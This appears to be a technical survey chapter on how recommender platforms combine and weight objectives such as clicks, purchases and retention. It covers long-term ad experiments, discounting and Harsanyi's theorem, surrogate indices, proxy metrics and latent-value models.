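In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied *ads blindness* at Google, in which people who see poor ads gradually stop clicking on any ads. Suppose extra ads raise ad clicks by 10% immediately, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 15%. Ad clicks then end up at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of their original level, a loss of 6.5%. A two-week test that captured only a fifth of the decline, or 3%, would show 1.10 × 0.97 = 1.067, a gain of 6.7%.

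During a long test, the immediate effect of the extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and these variations can be larger than the learned effect. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate the learned effect from these variations.

The first is to show both groups the same ads once the test is over. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups saw earlier, but the results arrive only at the end. The second is to show the extra ads each day to a new set of users who have otherwise seen the normal number. These users see the same ads that day as the long-term group, so a difference between them again reflects learning, and researchers can follow it as it develops.

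As a result, Google adjusted its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to include ads' long-term effect on users, which gave more emphasis to satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business, though their summary gives no revenue figures.

The music service Pandora ran a longer experiment, following almost 35 million listeners for 21 months, and published more detail in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Nine groups heard different numbers of ads, averaging from 2.7 to 5.0 an hour, while a control group heard the usual 3.6.

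In the first month, 1% more ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the reduction had grown to 0.07%. The gap between the groups kept growing for about a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, one additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1%.

Only about 18% of that reduction came from shorter listening on the days when people used Pandora. Fewer days of use accounted for 42%, and people who stopped listening altogether accounted for 40%. Measuring only listening time per day of use would have missed most of the effect, as the shop does when it counts clicks and purchases but not returns.

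Even over the longer horizon, adding ads at Pandora would increase the total number played. One more ad per hour is a 28% increase, so with 2.1% less listening, the service would still play about a quarter more ads. A one-month test would have misjudged the size of the effect but not its sign, whereas Google concluded that short tests could get the sign wrong as well. A platform can't tell from a short test alone whether the sign is right.

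Some platforms also keep a *holdout group*, a small set of users who see none of the changes under test. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that companies such as Facebook use these groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. A holdout group can show that a year of changes has driven people away, but it can't show which change was responsible.

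### Noise, confounding and slow feedback

Long-run estimates are sensitive to small errors in the return probability q, because the expected number of sessions is 1/(1 − q). If B's true return probability were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the long-run break-even ratio would be about 4.2 instead of 2. If it were 0.92, B would match A even on clicks and win at any positive purchase weight.

Real changes to a ranking usually have much smaller effects than the ten percentage points in the example. Raising a return probability from 90% to 90.1% would give the shop about 1% more sessions, which is worth having. But the shop would need about 720,000 visitors in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the effect or the service is smaller, a test can fail to settle whether the change helped. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a job-matching platform where users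 with too few matches tended to leave. The platform gave a small ranking boost to help users at risk. Fewer users left in the live test, but the difference was statistically inconclusive.

Logged data are easier to get than experimental data, but they can make a long-run effect look real when there is none. Suppose loyal customers return 95% of the time and casual visitors 75%, whatever they see. If 75% of the people who saw B were loyal, compared with 25% of those who saw A, the return rates in the log would be 90% for B and 80% for A. The shop would conclude that B brings people back and reduce its break-even ratio to 2, when the correct ratio is still 15.

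Goli and colleagues could check how serious this problem was at Pandora because they had both kinds of evidence. Estimates that didn't use the random assignment were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, implying that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions. In the experiment, more ads increased subscriptions, since subscribers could avoid the ads. The weights that Taobao's model learned for different horizons also rest on logged behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences between customers could bias the estimated effects. In their 41-day live test, spending was 0.36% higher than with a simpler spending-based score. That result supports the system as a whole but not the individual weights.

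Slow feedback limits how many weights a platform can try. If each test took a year, as Pandora's results suggest it might, testing five weight ratios one after another would take five years. Testing them together would leave fewer users for each, and either way the platform would probably have replaced its prediction models before the results came in. Google's studies took about three months each, so even a company with billions of searches had only a handful of results for learning how short-term measures predict long-term ones. Hohnhold and colleagues found that with so few examples, standard checks could make a model look more accurate than it was, and they preferred simple models that people could interpret.

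## When objectives are discounted at different rates

The best-known argument for combining objectives with a weighted sum is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi asked how a society should combine its members' preferences, but the "members" can also be a recommender's objectives, such as clicks and purchases. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves that Harsanyi's assumptions conflict with consistent planning when the objectives have different discount factors.

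### Harsanyi's argument for fixed weights

Harsanyi assumed that each member, and society as a whole, chooses between uncertain prospects according to the *von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms*. In plain words, these are:

- Preferences rank every pair of options, possibly as ties, and never run in a circle.
- Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and a third option to a gamble, at the same odds, between B and that third option. This axiom is called *independence*.
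- If A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of A is high enough, and worse when it is low enough.

Harsanyi also assumed *Pareto indifference*. If every member is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent too. The theorem then gives society's value for any option as

V = c + w_1 V_1 + ... + w_K V_K

where V_k is member k's value for the option, c is a constant, and the weights are the same in every situation.

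The weighted sum follows because Pareto indifference makes society's value depend only on the members' values. Under the axioms, a coin flip is worth the average of its two outcomes, both to each member and to society. The rule that combines the members' values into society's must therefore preserve averages, so it has to be linear. In the shop, an item with 70 clicks and 4 purchases per 1,000 showings must have a value halfway between those of A and B, because under each objective it is worth the same as a coin flip between them.

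The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be, or even guarantee that they are positive. Positive weights require the stronger assumption that society prefers an option if some members prefer it and none object. The theorem also assumes that all members agree on the probabilities.

### Work and play

Pitis illustrates the conflict with an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, because future play means little to the agent today. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Following Harsanyi, the agent adds the two discounted totals, here with equal weights.

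| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, play beats work by 0.5 to 0.3. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth only 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. An agent that replans every day never works and ends up with the worst plan in the table. (Working once and then always playing would be worse still, at 0.80.)

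For example, the play could be a funny video and the work a language lesson. A feed that weighs immediate enjoyment against slow benefit in this way would schedule the lessons for the next day, every day, so it would never show one.

The same thing can happen in the two-item shop. Suppose that visitors always come back, whichever item they see, and that the shop discounts clicks by a factor of 0.5 per session and purchases by a factor of 0.9. With a weight ratio of 10, always showing A is worth 0.40, always showing B is worth 0.68, and showing A once and then B is worth 0.70. In the previous section, the break-even ratio changed with the horizon because B brought visitors back. Here it changes because clicks lose value faster than purchases, and it falls from 15 for the current session to 8.3 for the next one. A ratio of 10 lies between the two, so the shop plans to show A now and switch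 to B next session. When that session arrives, it is the current one and its break-even ratio is 15, so the shop shows A again and keeps postponing the switch.

Most feeds don't make such plans. They rank today's items with today's weights, which in this example also means showing A forever.

### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis calls preferences *dynamically consistent* if today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches the ranking the agent will have tomorrow. The theorem also assumes that preferences are *Markovian*, meaning they depend on the current state and not on how the agent got there. It further requires that the rule for combining objectives work for any set of objectives that individually satisfy the axioms, and that each objective make some difference to the result.

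If there are at least three plans, none of them a mix of the other two, no rule can meet all these conditions. To see why, take two plans that start with the same recommendation today and differ from tomorrow on. Let d_1 be the first plan's lead on clicks, as valued tomorrow, and d_2 its lead on purchases. Today's rewards cancel, so Harsanyi's formula puts the lead at

w_1 γ_1 d_1 + w_2 γ_2 d_2

where γ_1 and γ_2 are the two discount factors. Dynamic consistency gives the combined preference a discount factor of its own, γ. Tomorrow's lead is w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2, so today's lead must also equal

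γ (w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2)

If the two plans tie on purchases, d_2 is zero and the expressions agree only if γ_1 = γ. If they tie on clicks, the expressions agree only if γ_2 = γ. Both kinds of tie exist. If one plan is better than a third on purchases and another is worse, mixing the two in the right proportions gives a plan that ties with the third. The same works for clicks. So all the discount factors must be equal.

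A platform with unequal discount factors may never reverse its plan. At a weight ratio of 20, for example, the shop prefers B for today and for every later session. But the theorem rules out any method that is safe for all objectives, and a platform that combines dozens of them can't easily check whether its own plans will reverse.

### Weights that change with time

Pitis solves this by letting preferences depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the work and play example, the weights after one day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Play is then worth 0.25 and work 0.27, as the agent predicted, so it goes to work.

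The number of possible histories generally grows exponentially with their length, but the agent can store one extra number per objective instead of its history, multiplying each number by γ_k/γ at each step. If the discount factors are constant, a count of the steps is enough. The shop's weight ratio would start at 10 and grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per session, to 18 in the second session and about 32 in the third.

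The rule fixes the ratios between the weights but not their overall scale, so γ still has to be chosen. Pitis suggests either setting it to the highest individual discount factor or rescaling the weights to sum to one at each step, and leaves the choice open as an ethical question. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, works out a version of the second option for people who share savings. The group's discount factor is then the weighted average of its members' factors. In Pitis's example, this average would start at 0.70, rise to 0.76 after one day, and approach 0.9 as the weight on play shrinks.

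Economists had found the same rule earlier. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, proved that a group that adds up its members' discounted values is consistent over time only if each member's weight shrinks in proportion to that member's discount factor. The group must then give up *time invariance*, which means ranking future options the same way whatever the date.

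Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, showed that memory can be necessary even if everybody receives the same rewards. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it at any time, which costs each $1 million that year and raises each one's income to $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives discounted totals in millions of dollars.

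| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Each year, expand with probability 1/4 | 10.00 | 3.67 | 13.67 |
| Expand after two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years, which the owners can do only if they know how many years have passed. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a counter is always enough to maximise the total. They also give an algorithm that finds the best plan efficiently if no two discount factors are too close together. The best plan that uses no memory is computationally harder to find and may also be worse.

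### The price of consistency

In the hotel example, the best plan ends with what Alice wanted from the start. Bahmani and colleagues show that, after enough steps, the most patient party always decides and the others only break ties. In the shop, the weight ratio passes 3,500 by the eleventh session, so clicks hardly count.

That is awkward for a recommender, because the shop would show A to a first-time visitor and B to a returning one with identical tastes, and it would have to decide when to start discounting for each visitor. An objective that counts only immediate responses has a discount factor of zero, so it would lose all its weight after the first recommendation. YouTube's ranking system measures immediate responses when it sets the weights on its secondary objectives, and its staff presumably want those objectives to matter on every visit.

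Pitis recognises that full consistency makes the first day's preferences binding forever, and there is no obvious reason why a user's first day on a platform should have that effect. As a compromise, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, in which the agent mixes a little of its current, undiscounted weights back in at each step. The parameter η sets how much of the old record the agent keeps. In a test, the agent's tastes shift over ten days towards occasional play.

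| η | Behaviour | Value as judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every tenth day | 3.105 |
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every tenth day | 2.635 |

When η is 0.9, the first day's preferences lose only 3% of their value, and the later ones are eventually satisfied. This result comes from a single small example, so a platform can't use it to choose η.

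Whether consistency is worth having depends on who is affected. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins who inherit a fortune in equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. When the twins are 70, a planner whose weights never change would transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, which is a reason for consistent planning when the same people are present throughout. But if successive generations decide how much oil to extract from a national deposit, each will probably weigh its own members' views afresh. A feed that serves one user for years resembles the twins' case in some ways, but people's tastes change, and they may not accept that enjoying videos last year reduces their claim to enjoy them now.

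Experiments don't settle the matter. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, had people choose on behalf of a group, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time by the study's definition. Millner and Heal object that the participants made only one-off choices. Nobody had to decide later whether to stick to a plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have.

### A shared discount factor, or different axioms

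The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to discount everything at the same rate. This is easy to defend for a shop that cares only about income, because a dollar that arrives next month is worth the same whether it comes from a click or a purchase. Slow benefits don't need a separate discount factor. If a lesson helps a student a year later, the platform can record the benefit then and discount it like everything else.

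But a shared factor may not change what the agent does. If work and play both had a factor of 0.9, always playing would be worth 5 and always working 3. The agent would still play every day, but this would now be the best plan. Choosing a shared factor therefore means deciding whose view of the future is right. That is harder when the objectives stand for different people, such as users, advertisers and creators, who may differ in patience. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct rate.

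One could also reject an axiom. Independence is the most disputed, and the Chebyshev rule from an earlier section violates it. At a weight ratio of 15, that rule ranks A and B equally but ranks a coin flip between them above either one. Anyone who thinks a balanced outcome is worth more than the average of two lopsided ones has a reason to doubt independence, and therefore Harsanyi's case for linear weights. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes a way to combine different discount rates into a preference that doesn't shift with the date, but it requires giving up expected discounted utility. The paper covers choices about when a reward arrives, which is a much simpler problem than ranking a feed.

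The first axiom is open to doubt too. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that being indifferent between two things is not the same as having no preference, and mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider impossible to compare. A platform may likewise be unable to compare enjoyment with learning, but it still has to put one of the two videos first.

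### Is one reward enough?

Pitis's theorem bears on a wider dispute about reinforcement learning. Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that maximising a reward can explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. The reward is a single number, which they say can represent "weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time" and attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases.

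Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They point out that weighted sums miss some trade-offs, as with item C in the shop. A single number also cannot represent strict priorities, such as never accepting more complaints for any gain in purchases, although with a fixed, finite stock of items a large enough penalty gives the same ranking. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, and its operators can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Their example from biology resembles Pitis's problem. Pain requires an immediate response but hunger can wait for hours or days, so they doubt that one signal could serve for both.

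Pitis's result supports part of each position. A fixed weighted sum of ordinary rewards can't always represent several objectives with different discount factors, but a single reward can if it is computed with weights that depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists whenever preferences over histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the agent can receive the change in total value at each step. Computing this reward may require remembering the whole history.

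A reward that depends only on the latest step requires one more axiom. Adding the same step before two histories must shrink the gap in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Work and play violate this axiom because a day's delay halves a lead in play but reduces a lead in work by only a tenth. So whether one reward is enough depends largely on whether it may use memory of earlier steps. Even if it may, Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments still apply. A platform that wants to change its weights over time needs a separate prediction for each objective, even if it ranks by a single score.

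*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) makes the latest argument for keeping objectives separate. Its example is a company that assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A dose can do harm within a day, over a month or over years, and the harm isn't proportional to the dose. Existing methods apply a non-linear formula at only one of these timescales, so the team searched for a schedule that did well on all three. The schedule they found mostly gave the least experienced worker the most toxic task.

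Mertens and colleagues take this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. Another, simpler explanation is that each of their three scores adds up the safety of the three workers, so keeping two safe can make up for harming the third. The example supports their point that different timescales call for different schedules, but tracking each worker's dose separately didn't protect the third worker, because the formula still combined the doses in this way.

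## Setting the weights from outcomes and from models of value

A shop that knows how much it earns from a click and from a purchase can use those earnings to set the ratio of their weights. A platform that wants people to be glad they visited, or to still be using it next year, has no such figure for a like or a reply, so it has to infer its weights from something else.

| Method | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
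|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuning | Live tests of a few settings | Keep the best | One set of weights for everybody | Misses better settings and goes out of date |
| Randomised weights | Outcomes under many random settings | Estimate the outcome of untried settings | The weights with the best cautious estimate | Outcome too noisy |
| Personalised weights | The same, plus facts about the user | Predict each setting's result | Weights for each request | Counts only immediate responses |
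| Surrogate or proxy metric | Past data on fast and slow outcomes | Predict the slow from the fast | A formula for judging tests | Part of the effect bypasses the fast outcomes |
| Latent-value model | One trusted response | Work out what the others imply | The chance that a user values an item | Wrong assumptions |
| Surveys | Users' answers | Predict answers from behaviour | Predicted satisfaction, or weights | Few answers, narrow questions |

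### Tuning by hand

Jeunen and colleagues describe how a short-video platform set its ranking weights before automating the process. The platform's model predicted nine responses, including likes, shares and ending the session. Staff used old data to find the weights that made the combined score correlate best with retention, meaning whether users came back. Then they adjusted those weights over several rounds of live tests.

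The method works because it measures results directly and needs no theory of how likes relate to loyalty. But nine weights have eight independent ratios, and testing five values of each would take 390,625 settings, which is far too many to try. Comparing many settings also makes the winner look better than it is. If ten settings are equally good, this overestimate averages about 1.5 standard errors.

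Tuned weights also become outdated. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) say in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* that new weights often take weeks or months to get from idea to launch. Meanwhile, engineers keep retraining the prediction model, which can change a channel's influence even if its weight stays the same.

Tests may also be too short to show long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The platforms' tests typically last between three days and three months, while the platforms care about results over quarters or years. Most participants weren't very worried by this, because they rarely see an effect change sign. Microsoft once looked for a significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction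 and didn't find one.

But the exceptions matter a lot for setting weights because they tend to involve signals of content quality. Facebook removed quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, and the penalties on clickbait and ad farms made the most difference. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks. After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group. In both cases, someone tuning the penalty with a short test would have weakened it, which would have reduced usage in the longer term. Participants also conceded that systematic evidence on reversals is scarce, partly because platforms rarely keep a test running for long.

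### Randomising the weights

Jeunen and colleagues replaced the rounds of tuning with one large experiment. Over three weeks, they gave 4.5 million users randomly drawn weights and logged what the users did. Their method, *multivariate policy learning*, treats a set of weights as an action, the way other methods treat a recommended item, and looks for the weights with the best long-term outcome.

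Let a_i be the weights user i received and r_i the outcome, such as whether the user came back. Let π_0(a) be the probability density with which the experiment drew weights a, and π(a) the density under a new policy. The estimated outcome of the new policy is

V = Σ [π(a_i)/π_0(a_i)] r_i / Σ [π(a_i)/π_0(a_i)]

Each user counts in proportion to a ratio, which is the probability that the new policy would give them the weights they had, divided by the probability that the experiment would. YouTube's correction for logged videos used the same kind of ratio. Dividing by the sum of the ratios makes the estimate less noisy.

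The platform wants a single set of weights, but almost no user in the log had exactly that set. The estimate therefore treats the new policy as if it drew weights from a bell curve around the chosen set. With a narrow curve, the result depends on only a few users. Widening the curve brings in users with quite different weights, and an extremely wide curve gives just the average outcome of the experiment.

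Picking the weights with the highest estimate would often mean picking a fluke. The method instead maximises a cautious lower bound, which is the estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty (1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval). The usual formula for the standard error is too optimistic when a few users dominate, so Jeunen and colleagues correct it. They multiply each user's ratio by the size of the outcome and find the largest share that any one user contributes to the total. One divided by that share is the *effective sample size*, m. In the error formula they then replace the number of users, N, with

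1 + N(m − 1)/m

This correction roughly doubles the margin of error if one user contributes half the total, but widens it by only about 1% if no user contributes more than 1%. In simulations, the best version of the correction cut the sample needed for reliable 95% intervals by a factor of 60 on average.

They also advise against drawing each weight uniformly from a fixed range. With eight weights, only about 17% of users would have every weight in the middle 80% of its range, so the log would contain little data on small adjustments. Also, as the candidate weights approach or cross an edge of the range, the sum in the denominator shrinks, which can falsely raise the estimate. Drawing from a bell curve avoids the edges and gives more users weights close to the current ones.

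Retention was too noisy to learn from, even with 4.5 million users. The interval for the learned weights was so wide that it included a 300% improvement. Jeunen and colleagues therefore used a *learnt reward*, a metric they had fitted to past experiments to detect real differences as reliably as possible. The improvement on this metric was statistically significant, and they then ran live tests on two platforms. The table gives 95% intervals for the change relative to the existing weights.

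| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The procedure raised the learnt reward on both platforms compared with hand-tuned weights, so it clearly works as an optimiser. The evidence that it serves a long-term goal is weaker, because retention here means opening the app the next day, each test lasted two weeks, and only platform B, which used separate weights for each feed, showed a clear gain in retention. The learnt reward also comes from a formula fitted to past tests, so part of the problem of choosing weights is now how to fit that formula.

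### Pinterest's weights for each request

A single set of weights for all users may suit few of them well. Zhou and colleagues built a system for Pinterest's home feed that picks weights separately for each request. It adjusts only the two weights that contribute most to the ranking score, which apply to saves and to views of related pins. Each can take seven values, which gives 49 combinations.

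The system uses random combinations on 1.25% of requests. From two weeks of this data, a model learns two probabilities for each user, context and combination: Q_save, the chance of at least one save, and Q_related, the chance of at least one view of a related pin. For a new request, the system picks the combination with the highest value of

α Q_related + (1 − α) Q_save

This is *one-step learning*, because it counts only the response to the current request. The model doesn't need retraining when α changes. Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values of α on a further week of random data, keeping the requests where the random combination matched the system's choice (about one in 49). They plotted the results so that managers could choose among trade-offs the system could deliver. This is close to what Roijers and colleagues recommended, though managers see only the trade-offs that a weighted sum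 of the two predictions can reach.

Three settings went into a two-week live test, each with 1% of home feed traffic.

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related views, predicted | Related views, live | Successful sessions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

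Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between the predicted and live results, but each is computed from only three points, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The predictions put the settings in the right order, but they overstated the gain in related views by a factor of four at α = 0.24 and got its sign wrong at α = 0.21. So managers could use the plot to decide which way to move α, but not to forecast how much they would gain.

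A further test is more convincing because it isolates the effect of personalisation. The system had raised the average weight on related views from 9.1 to 11.83. Zhou and colleagues gave one group of users the system's average weights on every request. Saves fell by 0.24% and successful sessions rose by 0.02%. With personalised weights, saves rose by 0.12% and successful sessions by 0.11%. So most of the benefit came from varying the weights between requests, not from changing their averages.

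Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system handles only two goals and counts only immediate responses. A single α can't represent a trade-off between three goals, and a grid with seven values for each of ten weights would have 282 million combinations. The restriction to immediate responses is more serious, because in the two-item shop the break-even ratio was 15 for one session but 2 over an unlimited horizon, and a one-step learner would never learn the second ratio.

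### Fast stand-ins for slow outcomes

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as tumour size does for survival in some cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. For a platform, the procedure would be:

1. In historical data, fit a model that predicts the slow outcome Y from the early responses S and what the platform already knew about the user, X. This prediction, μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], is the *surrogate index*.
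2. Run a short experiment and compute the index for every user in it.
3. Take the difference in the average index between the two groups as the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the idea on a job-training programme in California. They were able to estimate its effect on average employment over nine years from employment in the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of data.

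For the shop, the index takes a familiar form. Suppose its records show that 30% of visitors who ignore a recommendation come back within a week, compared with 50% of those who click without buying and 80% of those who buy. If every buyer clicks first, an item with c clicks and p purchases per 1,000 showings has a predicted number of returning visitors of

300 + 0.2c + 0.3p

This is a linear weighting with a weight ratio of 1.5, which the shop got from data instead of a manager's judgement. It predicts 320.6 returning visitors for A and 309.8 for B, so the shop shows A.

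*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work. The experiment must assign users at random. The early responses must have the same relationship to the slow outcome in the experiment as in the historical data. And once we know a user's early responses and background, also knowing which version the user saw must not help us predict the slow outcome. This last condition is called *surrogacy*, and in practice it means that the version affects the slow outcome only through the signals the platform measures.

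Suppose A is a garish gimmick that irritates people who don't click on it. Of the 900 visitors per thousand who ignore it, 28% come back instead of 30%. The shop doesn't record irritation, so the index stays at 320.6. The real number of returning visitors is 252 + 49 + 1.6 = 302.6, fewer than B's 309.8, so a two-percentage-point drop that the index misses is enough to make B the better choice.

Surrogacy can also fail when no effect bypasses the early signals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden cause, such as the customer loyalty that distorted the shop's logs, may affect both the early and the late outcome. A's 60 extra clicks might then bring nobody back. If B's four extra purchases still had their effect, B would bring back 1.2 more visitors than A. Adding more early signals helps with effects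 that bypass the existing ones, but it doesn't remove a hidden common cause.

Platforms have checked the method against longer tests, with fairly good results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used tests at Netflix. In 79% of the cases where the two-week index supported a launch, the two-month result did too, and the index identified 65% of the changes that passed at two months. Sigerson and colleagues cite 95% agreement between two-week and two-month decisions from the same study. Both figures can be right, because about 79% of the two-month results weren't significant, and the decisions agree easily when neither result supports a launch. Missing about a third of the good changes is tolerable if shorter tests let a platform run about 50% more of them. However, two months is much shorter than the two years it took for Facebook's clickbait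 result to reverse.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies trained on different outcomes, with revenue over 18 months as the long-term one. A policy that maximised revenue in the first few months did not detectably beat the status quo, whereas one trained on the surrogate index did about as well as one trained on the true 18-month figure. However, the comparison between those last two had little statistical power.

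### Learning from past experiments

Many workshop participants doubted that media platforms could ever remove the hidden common causes from their logs. They preferred to learn from past randomized experiments. A platform can find which early effects accompanied later ones across many experiments and build a *proxy metric* from them. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) found proxies for a large recommender that were eight times as sensitive as the metric for the main goal and consistently moved in the same direction.

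The main obstacle is a shortage of relevant long experiments. A proxy with ten components needs at least ten, and few platforms have that many. Chance differences between groups can also mislead. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its clicks and its retention will look high even if the change under test did nothing. Across many experiments with weak effects, these chance differences produce a strong correlation between clicks and retention. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

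Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studies what to do when a test measures both a sensitive proxy and the actual goal, or north star. The best weights for combining the two estimated effects are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

Here Σ describes how true effects vary across experiments, Ω is the noise between individual users, n is the number of users per group, and z is the significance threshold for a launch. Γ lists how closely each metric's true effect varies with the true effect on the goal. As n grows, the noise term approaches zero and all the weight moves to the goal.

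Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment groups, where the goal was plays and the proxy was clicks. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays.

| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (typical) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Netflix values clicks as much in a large test as in a small one. The weights change only because the larger test measures plays more precisely, for much the same reason that the user-optimal weights of Milli, Pierson and Garg depended on prediction error.

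These weights define a score for judging tests, and a platform takes a further risk if it also uses that score as a target. One workshop participant described a platform whose past tests link activity on day 7 to activity on day 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but the old link to day 60 may no longer hold. Participants also found that elaborate indices rarely did much better than a short-run measure of the goal, and that managers distrusted a score nobody could explain. For a platform with few long tests, the simple measure is probably the better choice, as long as the platform checks quality penalties separately.

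### Value as something unobserved

The methods so far all need an outcome the platform can eventually measure, usually retention or revenue. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) describes a method that doesn't need one. It treats whether a user values an item as an unobserved yes-or-no variable, and each recorded response as evidence about it. The platform then maximises the probability that the user values the item, given all of the user's recorded responses.

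The model needs an *anchor*, one response whose meaning the designers are prepared to assume. Suppose the shop adds a "not interested" button, visitors press it on 2% of showings, and the shop assumes that nobody presses it on a product they value. It also assumes that visitors value half of what they see. All the presses then come from the other half, where the rate must be 4%. If 1% of visitors who click on a product go on to press the button, a quarter of them must not have valued it, because a quarter of 4% is 1%. A click therefore implies a 75% chance of value. In general,

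P(valued | response) = 1 − (press rate after the response) / (press rate on unvalued items)

If 0.2% of buyers press the button, a purchase implies a 95% chance.

This calculation assumes that responses are independent of each other once we know whether the user values the item. The model is then close to a linear weighting, in which each rare response adds the logarithm of how many times more likely it is on a valued item than on an unvalued one. If clicks are twice as likely on valued items and purchases are six times as likely, a purchase gets log 6 / log 2, or about 2.6, times the weight of a click.

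But people often click on something to find out whether they dislike it. If they usually click before pressing the button, the press rate among clickers might be 5%, and the formula would give a probability of −25%.

Milli and colleagues ran into this problem on Twitter. They used three days of interactions with recommended notifications, covering millions of users, and took the "See less often" button as the anchor. When they modeled the responses as independent, most of the probabilities were negative, and they set these to zero. A second model included the steps that the app requires, such as opening a tweet before retweeting it. The full model also accounted for people being more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening.

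| Response | Independent responses | Required steps only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quote | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

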